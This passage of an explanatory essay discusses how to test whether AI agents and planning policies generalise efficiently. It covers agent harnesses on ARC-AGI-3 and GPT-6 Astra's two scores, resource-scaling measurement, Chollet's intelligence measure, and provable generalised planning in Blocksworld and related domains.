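Rodionov developed the new instruction while experimenting with ARC-AGI-3, so the gains there do not show that it works elsewhere. The AGI Maze results are better evidence because Rodionov did not use them to choose the instruction. Stop-and-report scored up to 5.23 points higher in seven of eight comparisons and 0.20 points lower in the eighth. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.50 points to a gain of 2.25. Each average comes from only two or three complete runs, and Rodionov does not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

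### A rule the agent already had

The last two columns of the table show agents that Rodionov adapted to ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent, which came from an earlier study, organises observations by level and attempt, requires Codex to keep a written account of how the game works, and uses a script to restart lost games. It contains no extra game rules or solutions. The general agent could have organised its files in the same way, as its prompt explicitly allowed, but it scored lower with both models.

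To isolate one of these differences, Rodionov changed Stop-and-report so that a script, rather than Codex, reset the game after each loss. The environment's description already told the agent to reset the game after losing and at no other time, but the new prompt forbade Codex to reset it at all. This change closed about 34–60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent.

The agent therefore had a useful rule but did not get the full benefit from it. Similarly, Gemini could describe a correct Blocksworld procedure but did not always carry it out.

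Practice on similar mazes did not reliably help either. In a further AGI Maze experiment, the agent solved seven tutorial mazes before a final, scored maze. With GPT-5.5, the tutorials lowered the score for both versions of the agent at both effort levels, in one case from 66.7% to 58.2%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised both scores by more than two points at xhigh effort, and at max effort they slightly lowered one and raised the other. The tutorials showed the whole map but the final maze hid it, so the agent may have developed habits that did not suit the final maze. Rodionov did not test this explanation.

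### More method or more computation?

The improved agents generally used more computation, which Rodionov measures as a weighted count of the text that the model reads and writes. By this measure, Stop-and-report used 2–52% more than Baseline on ARC-AGI-3 and about 7–40% more on AGI Maze. Rodionov warns that the experiments do not compare agents that use equal amounts of computation, so they cannot separate the effect of better use of information from that of extra or differently timed reasoning.

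The extra cost could account for some of the gains. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, Stop-and-report added 7.3 points and cost 4.8 million more units. Raising the effort to xhigh without changing the instruction added 22.9 points for 6.7 million more units, more than twice as many points per unit. An owner who could afford the higher cost would have gained more by raising the effort.

Extra computation is a less convincing explanation for the gain from scripted resets with GPT-5.6 Sol. At xhigh effort, the resets added 7.3 points and raised the cost by only 11%, whereas the same script tripled the cost with GPT-5.5 at high effort. Higher cost can also result from success, because an agent that reaches later levels plays more of the game.

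A claim that one agent works in many environments has to state how many actions or how much time the agent was allowed. Rodionov's agents could take up to 1,500 actions on an ARC-AGI-3 level and five times the reference number of steps in a maze, while each Terminal-Bench task had a time limit. Within each environment, all the agents compared had the same limits, but the limits for the three environments came from different rules. A general bounded method covering all three environments would need one formula, set in advance, that gives the limit for any task.

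### Where is the method?

When an agent succeeds, the method could be in the model, in the harness, or in the decisions of the developer who adjusted them. Researchers can investigate which by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

*TransHarness* (2026) kept the model fixed and tested harnesses that automatic methods had tuned on other tasks. The original harness scored 73.2% on a programming benchmark called DeepSWE. One tuned harness scored about the same, at 73.5%, and another scored 69.0%. Tuning had evidently changed the second harness in a way that suited the tuning tasks but made it worse on the new ones, so a harness can overfit even if nobody retrains the model.

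*Harness-S* (2026) did the reverse, moving a trained model into harnesses it had not used in training. The model still outperformed models trained by other methods, so some of what it had learned did not depend on the original harness. But it scored lower than it had in that harness, so the original harness also contributed to its success.

A model can also write its own harness, which reduces the developer's role. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked leading models to build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, try it on five games and revise it twice. Scores for the 27 resulting series of harnesses ranged from zero to nearly perfect. A good first version did not guarantee that later revisions would work on other games, or even preserve what the harness could do before. Top scores on all the public games had already been reported for systems that people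 had steered, so good designs existed, but the models could not reliably find them alone.

How much the harness matters is clearest when the model and the games stay the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, and Rodionov's study adds two more:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
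|---|---|
| Official ARC-AGI-3 harness | 13.3% |
| Same games, with retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent (Baseline, max effort) | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's specialised agent (max effort) | 97.9% |

The table is not a controlled comparison, because the last two agents could run programs and save files, and the limits on their actions may have differed. It does show that the claim "GPT-5.6 Sol can play these games" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

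### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The same issue affected the first results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores come from the benchmark's semi-private games, which are separate from the public ones.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the conversation when it becomes long.

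The two headline scores also used different levels of effort. At max effort, the adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 98.6%, a gain of about 36 points. At high effort, it raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9%, a gain of about 45 points. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score without it.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. This is still a very large improvement, but it is 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

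### Is the harness part of the agent?

OpenAI argued in July, before Astra's release, that a test should include the harness features its models normally have. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and they also do so in ChatGPT and Codex. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. On this view, the harness is part of the agent, so a test that removes the agent's memory evaluates a different agent from the one people use.

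If so, 99.9% is the relevant score for Astra, and it is strong evidence that one fixed agent can learn many unfamiliar games of this type. This evidence applies only to that combination of model and harness. Putting Astra into another company's product creates a new agent, which may not do as well. Procedures built into the harness also affect how general the agent is. Rodionov's reset script makes the agent better at ARC-AGI-3 but would not help with a maze or a command-line task.

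ARC Prize, by contrast, uses its Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games with only its own notes. If the adapter counts as outside help, Astra's score is 62.7%, and Astra by itself does not have a method that works on nearly all the games. The model's success depends on the harness, since changing it lowers the score from 99.9% to 54.8% at the same effort.

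The problem with this second view is that no language model can play without some harness. The Standard harness also controls what the model sees and what it may keep. The score of 62.7% is therefore Astra's result with one particular minimal harness, and a different minimal harness might give a higher or lower score.

What the harness supplies seems to matter more than whether it is counted as part of the agent. A person who can multiply large numbers only with pencil and paper still knows how to multiply, because the paper stores the working and does not choose the steps. The Provider Adapter is similar, since it preserves or condenses Astra's own reasoning and adds no rules for any game. Counting the adapter as part of the agent is reasonable, provided that whoever makes the claim states this and includes the adapter's memory and computation in the budget. A harness with a separate procedure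 for each environment is closer to the collection of specialists described earlier, and its success gives little reason to expect success in a new environment.

The developer's contribution to an agent's success is harder to see in a finished agent. OpenAI already used the two settings in its products, but it recommended them for this benchmark after studying Sol's failures on the public games. Rodionov's instruction is worded generally, but it also came from experiments on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators can limit this influence by fixing the model, harness and budget first, then choosing environments that the developers have not seen. If someone has to adjust the agent before it succeeds in one of these environments, the original agent failed there, and evaluators need to test the adjusted agent in another new environment.

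## How can tests show that a method is efficient as well as successful?

Fixing the budget before a test lets evaluators compare agents fairly, but a pass then shows only that the agent stayed within it. It does not show how quickly the agent's resource use rises as the tasks get larger.

Suppose the limit is one million steps per task and each task has a size n. Method A takes 2^n steps and method B takes 100n². Both find the right answer given enough steps.

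| Size n | Steps for method A (2^n) | Steps for method B (100n²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 19,600 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 22,500 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 36,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 (over budget) | 40,000 |
| 100 | about 10^30 (over budget) | 1,000,000 |

Method A passes at every size up to 19 and method B at every size up to 100, so a test that stops at 19 gives both a perfect score. Method A is also more efficient than method B up to size 14, so an evaluator who compared their efficiency only on small tasks would prefer the wrong method.

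A and B do differ in how fast the number of steps they need grows with size. From size 10 to size 19, that number grows 512-fold for A and about 3.6-fold for B. This difference determines how much a higher step limit would help. With a limit a thousand times higher, A would get from size 19 to size 29, while B would get from 100 to 3,162.

### What a fitted curve cannot show

Evaluators rarely know the formula for an agent's resource use, so they have to fit a curve to the amounts they record. This method easily distinguishes A from B, because A's resource use doubles with every extra unit of size, while B's rises by only 11% from size 18 to size 19. But the curve is based only on the sizes tested.

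A third method might take 100n² + 2^n/1,000,000 steps. At size 19, the second term adds about half a step to a total of 36,100, too little for any evaluator to notice. At size 40, it adds 1.1 million steps, and the method goes over budget. A curve fitted to the small tasks would have predicted success up to size 100.

Tasks of the same size can also take different amounts of time. If one puzzle in 10,000 takes exponentially long, a random sample of a few hundred will probably include no such puzzles, and the curve will show only how long the ordinary ones take.

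Failed attempts also make efficiency harder to measure. When an agent reaches its resource limit, the evaluator learns that it would have needed more to finish the task, but not how much more. Leaving these attempts out makes resource use appear to grow more slowly than it does, because it removes the most demanding tasks from the data.

### Searching for a plan or following a policy

Planning programs usually search, using a model of the environment to work out where different actions would lead until one sequence reaches the goal. If there are 10 possible actions at each step and the goal is 20 steps away, there are 10^20 sequences to consider. Good programs avoid most of them, but the number they examine can still increase very rapidly as the tasks grow. A policy makes one decision per step, or 20 for a 20-step plan.

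Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained neural networks by using them to guide searches. Each search repeatedly extends the path with the lowest total of steps taken so far plus twice the network's estimate of the steps remaining. The results improve the network's estimates, which then guide the next search. After training, the network can continue to guide a search, or it can act as a policy by always taking the action it rates highest.

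They trained a separate network for each of ten families of planning tasks and tested each one on 90 tasks, many of them far larger than the training tasks. The search could examine up to 10,000 possibilities or run for an hour. The table gives the share of tasks solved in five of the families. LAMA is a standard planning program that searches without learning.

| Task family | Network as a policy | Network guiding a search | LAMA |
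|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

The Blocksworld network trained on puzzles with fewer than 30 blocks, and as a policy it solved puzzles with up to 488. Adding search made it worse. Aichmüller and colleagues say this is partly because the large tests offer so many actions that a search soon uses up its budget. The most extreme case, a problem from the Childsnack family, has 46.7 million possible first actions. They also say the network is better at ranking the actions available in one situation, which is all a policy needs, than at comparing situations far apart in the search.

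The average plan length in Transport was 52 steps with search and 448 with the policy. Each average covers only solved tasks, and search solved fewer. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from long tasks that only the policy solved, rather than from search finding better plans for the same tasks.

Search did much better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. On 1,000 puzzles with a 10 × 10 grid and four boxes, the policy solved 681 and the guided search solved all 1,000. The search examined an average of 207 possibilities, about six times the minimum, to find plans of 36 steps. It took 22 seconds per puzzle, while the policy took 4 seconds on each puzzle it solved.

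Complexity theory suggests that no compact policy can solve every Sokoban puzzle. Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick proved in 1999 that deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is NP-hard, as is finding shortest plans in Blocksworld, so there is probably no fast algorithm for this problem. Suppose a policy chose each move quickly and solved every solvable puzzle within a polynomial number of moves. A computer could then quickly decide whether a given puzzle is solvable by running the policy for that many moves and checking whether it had succeeded.

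This argument concerns puzzles of unlimited size, so it does not explain the policy's 319 failures. Puzzles with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid form a finite family, so a large enough table could store the right move for every position. The argument does imply that search cannot avoid the difficulty at larger sizes, because a search that was always fast would also quickly decide which puzzles are solvable.

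A method that wastes steps may be easier to extend to large tasks than one that aims for the shortest plan. In Spanner, one simple strategy is to pick up every spanner along the way, even those the task doesn't need. Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that training was unstable there because it pushed the network towards shortest plans and away from this strategy. The trained network still solved all 90 tests.

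### Efficiency in learning

Steps are only one of the resources an agent uses. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned with the information an agent needs before it can do a task. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

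ω · θ · GD / (P + E)

- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and **ω** is the value placed on reaching it.
- **P**, for priors, is the share of the information in the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training.
- **E**, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, measured against the same total.
- **GD**, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the starting system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

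Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training, counting those that fail to reach θ as zero, and then averages the results over all the tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge (P) of 0.1. The first needs experience (E) of 0.3 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second learns less from each example, so it needs an E of 0.7 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75. If an agent starts with the complete solution in memory, its GD is zero, so it scores zero even though it solves the task.

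Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on the lengths of shortest programs. The formula also counts information but not computation, which Chollet discusses separately. A system could therefore learn from very few examples and still need 2^n steps for each task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the only true one.

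### Counting actions

The ARC-AGI-3 games measure something easier to count. An agent has to discover the rules by playing, so the number of actions it takes reflects how quickly it learns as well as how well it plans. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game. The designers ranked those who completed a level by their number of actions and used a result near the middle as the human baseline, h. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

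(h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. The formula gives no extra credit for efficiency beyond 1.15 times the baseline, so one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. In official tests, the agent has to stop after five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

Later levels count for more toward the score. In a five-level game, level 1 contributes 1/15 and level 5 contributes 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 40%. An agent that completes all five levels with about 1.6 times as many actions as the baseline also scores 40%. Because the score doesn't distinguish an agent that failed from one that was only slow, anyone interested in a general method needs to see the levels completed and the actions taken separately.

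The action count excludes thinking, so an agent can reason for hours or simulate a million moves between key presses without changing its score. The designers chose this measure partly because it allows a direct comparison with people, whose thinking isn't counted either. It makes sense when actions are expensive or risky, as they are for a robot. The official leaderboard also shows the cost of each run on a second axis, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports the amount of text its agents processed alongside their scores.

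Limits on computation can vary widely between systems playing ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists some systems that had one graphics processor and nine hours, and others that had no time limit. The two groups also played different sets of games, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone which systems were more efficient.

The benchmark is not suited to measuring how resource use grows with task size either. Its designers avoided games that repeat one mechanic at increasing scales because they wanted later levels to combine several ideas. This is a sensible way to test learning, but fitting a curve to that growth requires the kind of game they left out.

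### Counting examples

A human baseline shows how an agent compares with people, but people may be far from the best possible performance. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) presents a benchmark with a calculated standard. A hidden program turns one string of zeros and ones into another. The language model sees up to eight examples of inputs and outputs, one at a time, and must predict the output for a new input.

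The hidden programs use a language with only five instructions, so the researchers could list all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Their reference predictor works in three steps:

1. It gives every program a weight, with more weight for shorter programs.
2. It removes every program that disagrees with the examples so far.
3. It adds up the weights of the remaining programs according to the output they predict.

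If every remaining program predicts either 01 or 10, and those that predict 01 have three times the total weight of those that predict 10, the reference predictor gives 01 a probability of 75%. No other predictor does better on average on tasks drawn at random according to these weights.

The reference reached 98% accuracy after four examples and 100% after five. The language models averaged 62% after eight. On the tasks it solved, the typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the reference. This comparison leaves out the tasks the model never solved, so it probably makes the models look more efficient than they are.

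The mistakes suggest that the models often relied on surface patterns. Among wrong answers after eight examples, 70% were exact copies of an output the model had already seen. Ozelim and Zenil also counted 13,702 cases in which an extra example changed a model's answer from wrong to right, and 6,545 in which it changed the answer from right to wrong. The reference changed from right to wrong about once for every nine changes from wrong to right, and it always recovered.

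Nobody told the models which programming language the hidden programs used or how the weights worked. A model with different assumptions about the rules might need more examples even if it reasoned perfectly from them. The researchers also selected the tasks by length and difficulty, so the reference may not be the best predictor for this set. Different assumptions explain the lost answers less convincingly, because the examples contain no errors and each one can only rule out wrong programs.

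The reference is efficient in its use of examples but not in computation. Like Levin search, it goes through every program up to some length, and each extra instruction means five times as many strings to check. A language model that needs more examples may use far less computation on longer programs.

### Counting dollars

A dollar total combines many of these costs. Epoch AI tested five models on 68 Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution including failed attempts.

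The score of 2 depends on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, many attempts cost more than $500. Epoch AI later corrected the costs and excluded a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68 on the same attempts. The software also gave Astra the wrong remaining budget, and Astra might have worked differently with the right one.

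Epoch AI reports a total cost of over $220,000 for five solved problems, or about $44,000 each, including the later, less systematic attempts. All 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems failed.

Solving the same problem several times shows more about cost than solving it once. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 each, and problem 126 in all four attempts, at $154 to $249 each. The table shows how many of these solutions would have fit within smaller budgets.

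| Budget per attempt | Problem 74 | Problem 126 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The table is only a rough guide, because the set-ups varied and an agent with a smaller budget might pace itself differently. It also covers two problems that Astra can solve reliably, and they have no common measure of size, so nobody can use these figures to predict the cost of solving a third. Epoch AI leaves it to future work to study systematically how the number of solutions grows with the budget. Dollar costs also fall whenever a company cuts its prices, even if the method stays the same.

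### Should the cost of training count?

None of these dollar figures includes the cost of creating Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to a $2,000 figure for one of Astra's earlier results. He calls the price fantastic but says a full account would add some of the cost of developing the model and of any failed attempts.

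The usual reply is that developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every later task. If a model cost $1 billion to train, training would add 10 cents to the cost of each task if the model did 10 billion tasks, but $200 million if it did only five.

The same calculation applies to the Blocksworld policy. Aichmüller and colleagues trained five versions for 12 hours each and kept the best. Those 60 hours come to 40 minutes per puzzle over the 90 test puzzles, or about a fifth of a second per puzzle over a million. The reply is therefore good for a policy that many people will use, but weak for one trained to solve a handful of tasks. Failed attempts, unlike training, recur with each new batch of tasks, so the time they take should count as running time.

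Whether to include training also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Chollet's formula counts all relevant experience, no matter how many tasks come later, because it measures how well a system learns. Someone choosing between two finished agents may care only about price and running costs.

How the work required grows with task size depends on whether the developers have to train the agent again for larger tasks. If they do not, training is a fixed amount of work, and method B's work per task still grows as 100n² however much training it needed. If every increase in size requires more training, that training is part of the work of solving tasks of that size, just like a new prompt for each size of puzzle. The Blocksworld policy needed no further training between 29 blocks and 488.

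## When can a policy be proved to solve every task in a family?

A policy that solves Blocksworld puzzles with 488 blocks might fail at 489. Testing can't cover every larger size, but a proof can if the family is described precisely. In generalised planning, researchers look for one policy or program that solves every instance of a planning domain, and sometimes prove that they have found one.

### Three conditions

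A domain lists the kinds of facts that can hold, such as "block x is on block y", and the available actions with their requirements and effects. An instance, which earlier sections called a task, adds the objects, a starting situation and a goal. Researchers usually write both in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A general policy chooses actions in any instance of the domain, however many objects there are.

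Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, rely on a theorem about when such a policy works. A policy solves a collection of instances exactly when it meets three conditions on all of them:

- It is closed, meaning that it always has a next move. Wherever the policy can lead, if the goal is still attainable but not yet reached, it allows at least one action.
- It is safe, meaning that it never leads to a dead end, a situation from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. In the Spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way path to tighten some nuts, and each spanner works only once. If he walks past too many spanners, he can't go back for them.
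- It is acyclic, meaning that it cannot go on forever. A robot that keeps picking up a block and putting it back always has a next move and never reaches a dead end, but it never finishes either.

A policy that is acyclic, safe and closed always reaches a goal. Every run must eventually stop, because the policy is acyclic. It cannot stop at a dead end, because the policy is safe, or where the goal is still attainable but unreached, because the policy is closed, so it must stop at a goal. Conversely, a policy that breaks any of these conditions has at least one run that never reaches the goal. If a policy allows several actions in the same situation, the conditions must hold whichever one the agent takes.

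The theorem puts no useful limit on the number of steps, because an acyclic policy might pass through a great many arrangements of the blocks before reaching the goal. Showing that a policy is a general bounded method therefore also requires proving the bound.

### A proof for any number of blocks

For the Blocksworld rule (put every block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up), one short argument proves both success and the bound. Take any solvable puzzle with n blocks. Let u be the number of blocks currently resting on another block, and k the number that the goal places on another block. During building, call a block unfinished if the goal places it on another block and the rule has not yet put it there. The proof uses a quantity Φ, which turns out to be the number of moves left:

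- During unstacking, Φ = u + k.
- During building, Φ is the number of unfinished blocks.

The argument has five steps:

1. Unstacking never gets stuck. If any block rests on another, the top block of that tower is clear, and the table has room for it.
2. Each unstacking move lowers Φ by one, because u falls by one and k stays the same. When u reaches zero, every block is on the table, all k blocks are unfinished, and building starts with Φ = k.
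3. Building never gets stuck. Pick any unfinished block and go down its goal tower until you reach an unfinished block x whose neighbour below, y, is not unfinished. There must be one, because the lowest block of the tower belongs on the table. Nothing is on x, since the rule puts blocks on x only after x is in place. Nothing is on y either, since x is the only block that the goal puts there. The rule can therefore move x onto y.
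4. Each building move lowers Φ by one, because x is now finished. Later moves leave x alone, since the rule moves only unfinished blocks.
5. Φ is a whole number and cannot fall below zero, so the rule must stop. It stops only when no block is unfinished, and the goal then holds.

Steps 1 and 3 show that the rule is closed, and the steady fall in Φ shows that it is acyclic. The rule is also safe, because Blocksworld has no dead ends. From any arrangement, one can unstack everything and start building.

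Every tower has a bottom block on the table, so u and k are each at most n − 1. The rule therefore takes at most 2n − 2 moves, two fewer than the 2n stated earlier. In the three-block example, with c on a and a goal of a on b on c, u is 1 and k is 2, which gives the three moves counted before. The argument holds for every n, so it covers infinitely many puzzles.

### Learning rules from small instances

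People invented that rule, but a program can also learn a policy from small instances. Bonet and Geffner's method produces rules about features, which are properties that make sense in every instance. If the goal is to clear a particular block A, two features are enough: whether the robot's gripper is holding a block, and how many blocks are above A. The policy has two rules:

1. If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above A, pick up a block so that the number above A falls.
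2. If the gripper is holding a block, put it down without changing the number above A.

The number of blocks above A never rises, so it can change only finitely many times. While it stays the same, the gripper can go from full to empty but not back. So the policy must stop in every instance, and a program can check this from the form of the rules alone. If the second rule allowed the number above A to change, the robot could put the block back on the same tower and pick it up again forever.

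To learn such rules, the program generates a large pool of candidate features and uses an ordinary planner to produce an example plan. It selects features and rules that allow the moves in the plan and guarantee that the policy stops. Then it runs the policy on the training instances. If the policy gets stuck, the program adds a move that the planner recommends, and if the policy reaches a dead end, the program forbids the move that led there.

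The finished policy is thus acyclic on every instance of the domain, but the program has checked that it is closed and safe on the training instances only. Bonet and Geffner say that the older method they build on does not guarantee correct generalisation, but that a person can establish it by analysing the policy. The same holds for their own policies.

Bonet and Geffner tried the method on 34 domains and obtained policies that solved all the training instances in 20. For 14 of those 20, generalising a single example plan was enough. In the other 14 domains, the program ran out of time in three, and in 11 the pool lacked a feature that the policy needed. Solving the training instances was sometimes a weak result. For a small version of Sokoban, the program spent nearly eight hours on eight instances and produced 50 rules, which they call highly overfitted.

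They then tested 14 of the policies on much larger instances. The Blocksworld policy, for example, came from puzzles with 10 blocks and was tested on puzzles with 20 to 45. Whenever the rules allowed no next action, they used a short search to find a way to continue. With the search, 13 policies solved every test instance, while the policy for Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, solved 41.7%. Without it, only ten would have solved every instance, because the Childsnack policy, the Blocksworld policy and two policies for sliding-tile puzzles sometimes got stuck. All four had been closed on every training instance, so the training check had missed gaps that appeared only at larger sizes.

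### Working backwards from the goal

Another method derives rules by goal regression, working backwards from a goal to find the facts that a plan needs. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, use it in a planner called Moose. In their example, a robot has to bring a cake from the backyard to the kitchen, where there is also a dog. The last action of the plan is to put the cake down in the kitchen. To do this, the robot must be in the kitchen and holding the cake, but the dog doesn't matter.

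Moose replaces the names with variables to get the rule "if the robot is at a place and holding an object that belongs there, put it down". Starting one step earlier in the plan, it gets "if the robot is holding an object that belongs somewhere else, go there and put it down". The four-action plan yields four rules, which apply to any object and any two places.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable set of training problems, the learned rules solve every problem in a family that meets two assumptions. The agent must be able to achieve the goals one at a time, in any order, by following the shortest plan for each. Those plans must stay below a fixed length, however large the problem is.

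The three-block puzzle violates the first assumption. If the agent puts a on b first, it has to take a off again before it can put b on c. If it puts b on c first, b and c are both on top of a and have to come off before a can move. Chen and colleagues tested the one-at-a-time approach on competition problems from 38 domains. It produced valid plans for 590 of the 1,184 problems on which it finished within the time and memory limits.

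The theorem also guarantees only that a sufficient training set exists, not that the one someone uses is sufficient. The training problems in the proof can be exponentially large in the size of the domain description. In practice, the researchers trained Moose five times on each of several domains, not all of which met the first assumption, and the only failures were in two runs on Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane), which each missed one problem.

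### Networks that estimate the distance to the goal

The quantity Φ in the Blocksworld proof is a value function, which assigns a number to every situation. Ståhlberg and colleagues explain that if the number is zero only at goals and every other situation has a move that lowers it, then a policy that always moves to the lowest available value solves every instance.

A neural network can learn such a function by estimating how many steps remain. Researchers often use a graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for each object and repeatedly updates it from the facts that connect the object to others. The same network can process any number of objects. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained such networks to choose moves on Blocksworld puzzles with four to seven blocks. The networks solved all 49 test puzzles, which had 8 to 20 blocks.

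A five-step argument shows that Φ falls at every move the rule makes, whereas the results for the networks cover 49 puzzles. In the usual test, the program that runs the network also helps it by forbidding any move back to a situation already visited. Each instance has finitely many situations, so the run must end, though perhaps with no permitted move left. A pass therefore shows that the network succeeded with the help of the program's memory of visited situations, without which it might have gone round in circles.

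Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, examined how a policy's success rate changes with instance size. Tests often use instances from planning competitions, which leave large gaps between sizes and have few instances at each, so the measured success rate at any one size is mostly 0% or 100%. Gros and colleagues instead generated enough random instances at every size to estimate the success rate with a set precision. For a Blocksworld network, this revealed a gradual decline that the competition instances had hidden.

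They also changed how developers choose among the copies of a network saved during training. The usual method tests each copy on a fixed set of instances somewhat larger than the training ones. Their method starts one object above the largest training instance and increases the size as long as the copy solves at least 30% of the instances. The table shows the largest number of objects each chosen copy reached before its success rate stayed below a threshold.

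| Domain | Fixed set, chosen by prediction error | Fixed set, chosen by instances solved | Growing set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Visitall | 64 | 196 | 484 |

The growing set gave the best result in all nine domains tested. All three methods chose from the same training run, so copies trained on the same small instances failed at very different sizes. Even the best Blocksworld copy did not scale beyond 59 blocks, so it had not learned a general policy. Gros and colleagues left out Spanner and Miconic, a domain about operating a lift, because every learned policy solved every instance. Those results are good evidence that the policies work, but only at the sizes tested.

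Newer networks can solve much larger problems. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies in Classical Planning*, let the network choose among situations that a limited search can reach, rather than only those one action away. After training on problems with at most 20 blocks, it solved all 90 Blocksworld tests, including one with 488 blocks. Over ten domains it solved 668 of 900 instances, while LAMA solved 586. It solved only 13 of 90 in Sokoban and none in Floortile, a domain about painting floor tiles. The network's totals are probably slightly too high, because the researchers tested five saved copies of it and reported the best outcome.

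### Programs written by language models

A language model can write one program for a whole domain instead of a separate plan for each task. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 in seven domains. GPT-4 summarised each domain, proposed a strategy in words and wrote it as a Python program. An automatic system ran the program on training tasks and sent any errors back to GPT-4 for correction.

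Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* that this worked well in five of the seven domains but had difficulty with a larger set. If the strategy was wrong, GPT-4 would write a program that implemented it anyway. Stein and colleagues therefore had the model write its strategy as detailed pseudocode and follow it on a few small tasks before writing any Python. A separate program checked the resulting plans. In Logistics, this showed that the first strategy omitted unloading a package from the truck before loading it onto a plane.

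With the best of four language models, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test tasks over 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task. The researchers then analysed these programs by hand and concluded that each one solves every task its domain's instance generator can produce, which the test scores alone could not establish.

A written program makes such an analysis possible. A Python loop can repeat the same step as often as necessary, whereas Gemini did not do so reliably in large puzzles. People can read the program, reason about each line and run it on tasks of any size. Using it also takes little computation, because the language model is needed for each domain rather than for each task.

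Some guarantees can come from how a policy works. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) generate Python policies that are provably sound for the PDDL domain without a separate checker. Soundness normally means that any plan the policy returns is valid. A policy that never returned a plan would also be sound, so soundness does not establish that a policy solves every instance.

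### A proof that a computer can check

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, automate the proof as well. They use Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. Their method works as follows:

1. An automatic converter translates the PDDL domain into Lean.
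2. People supply a formal description of the valid instances, along with some facts that remain true throughout every plan.
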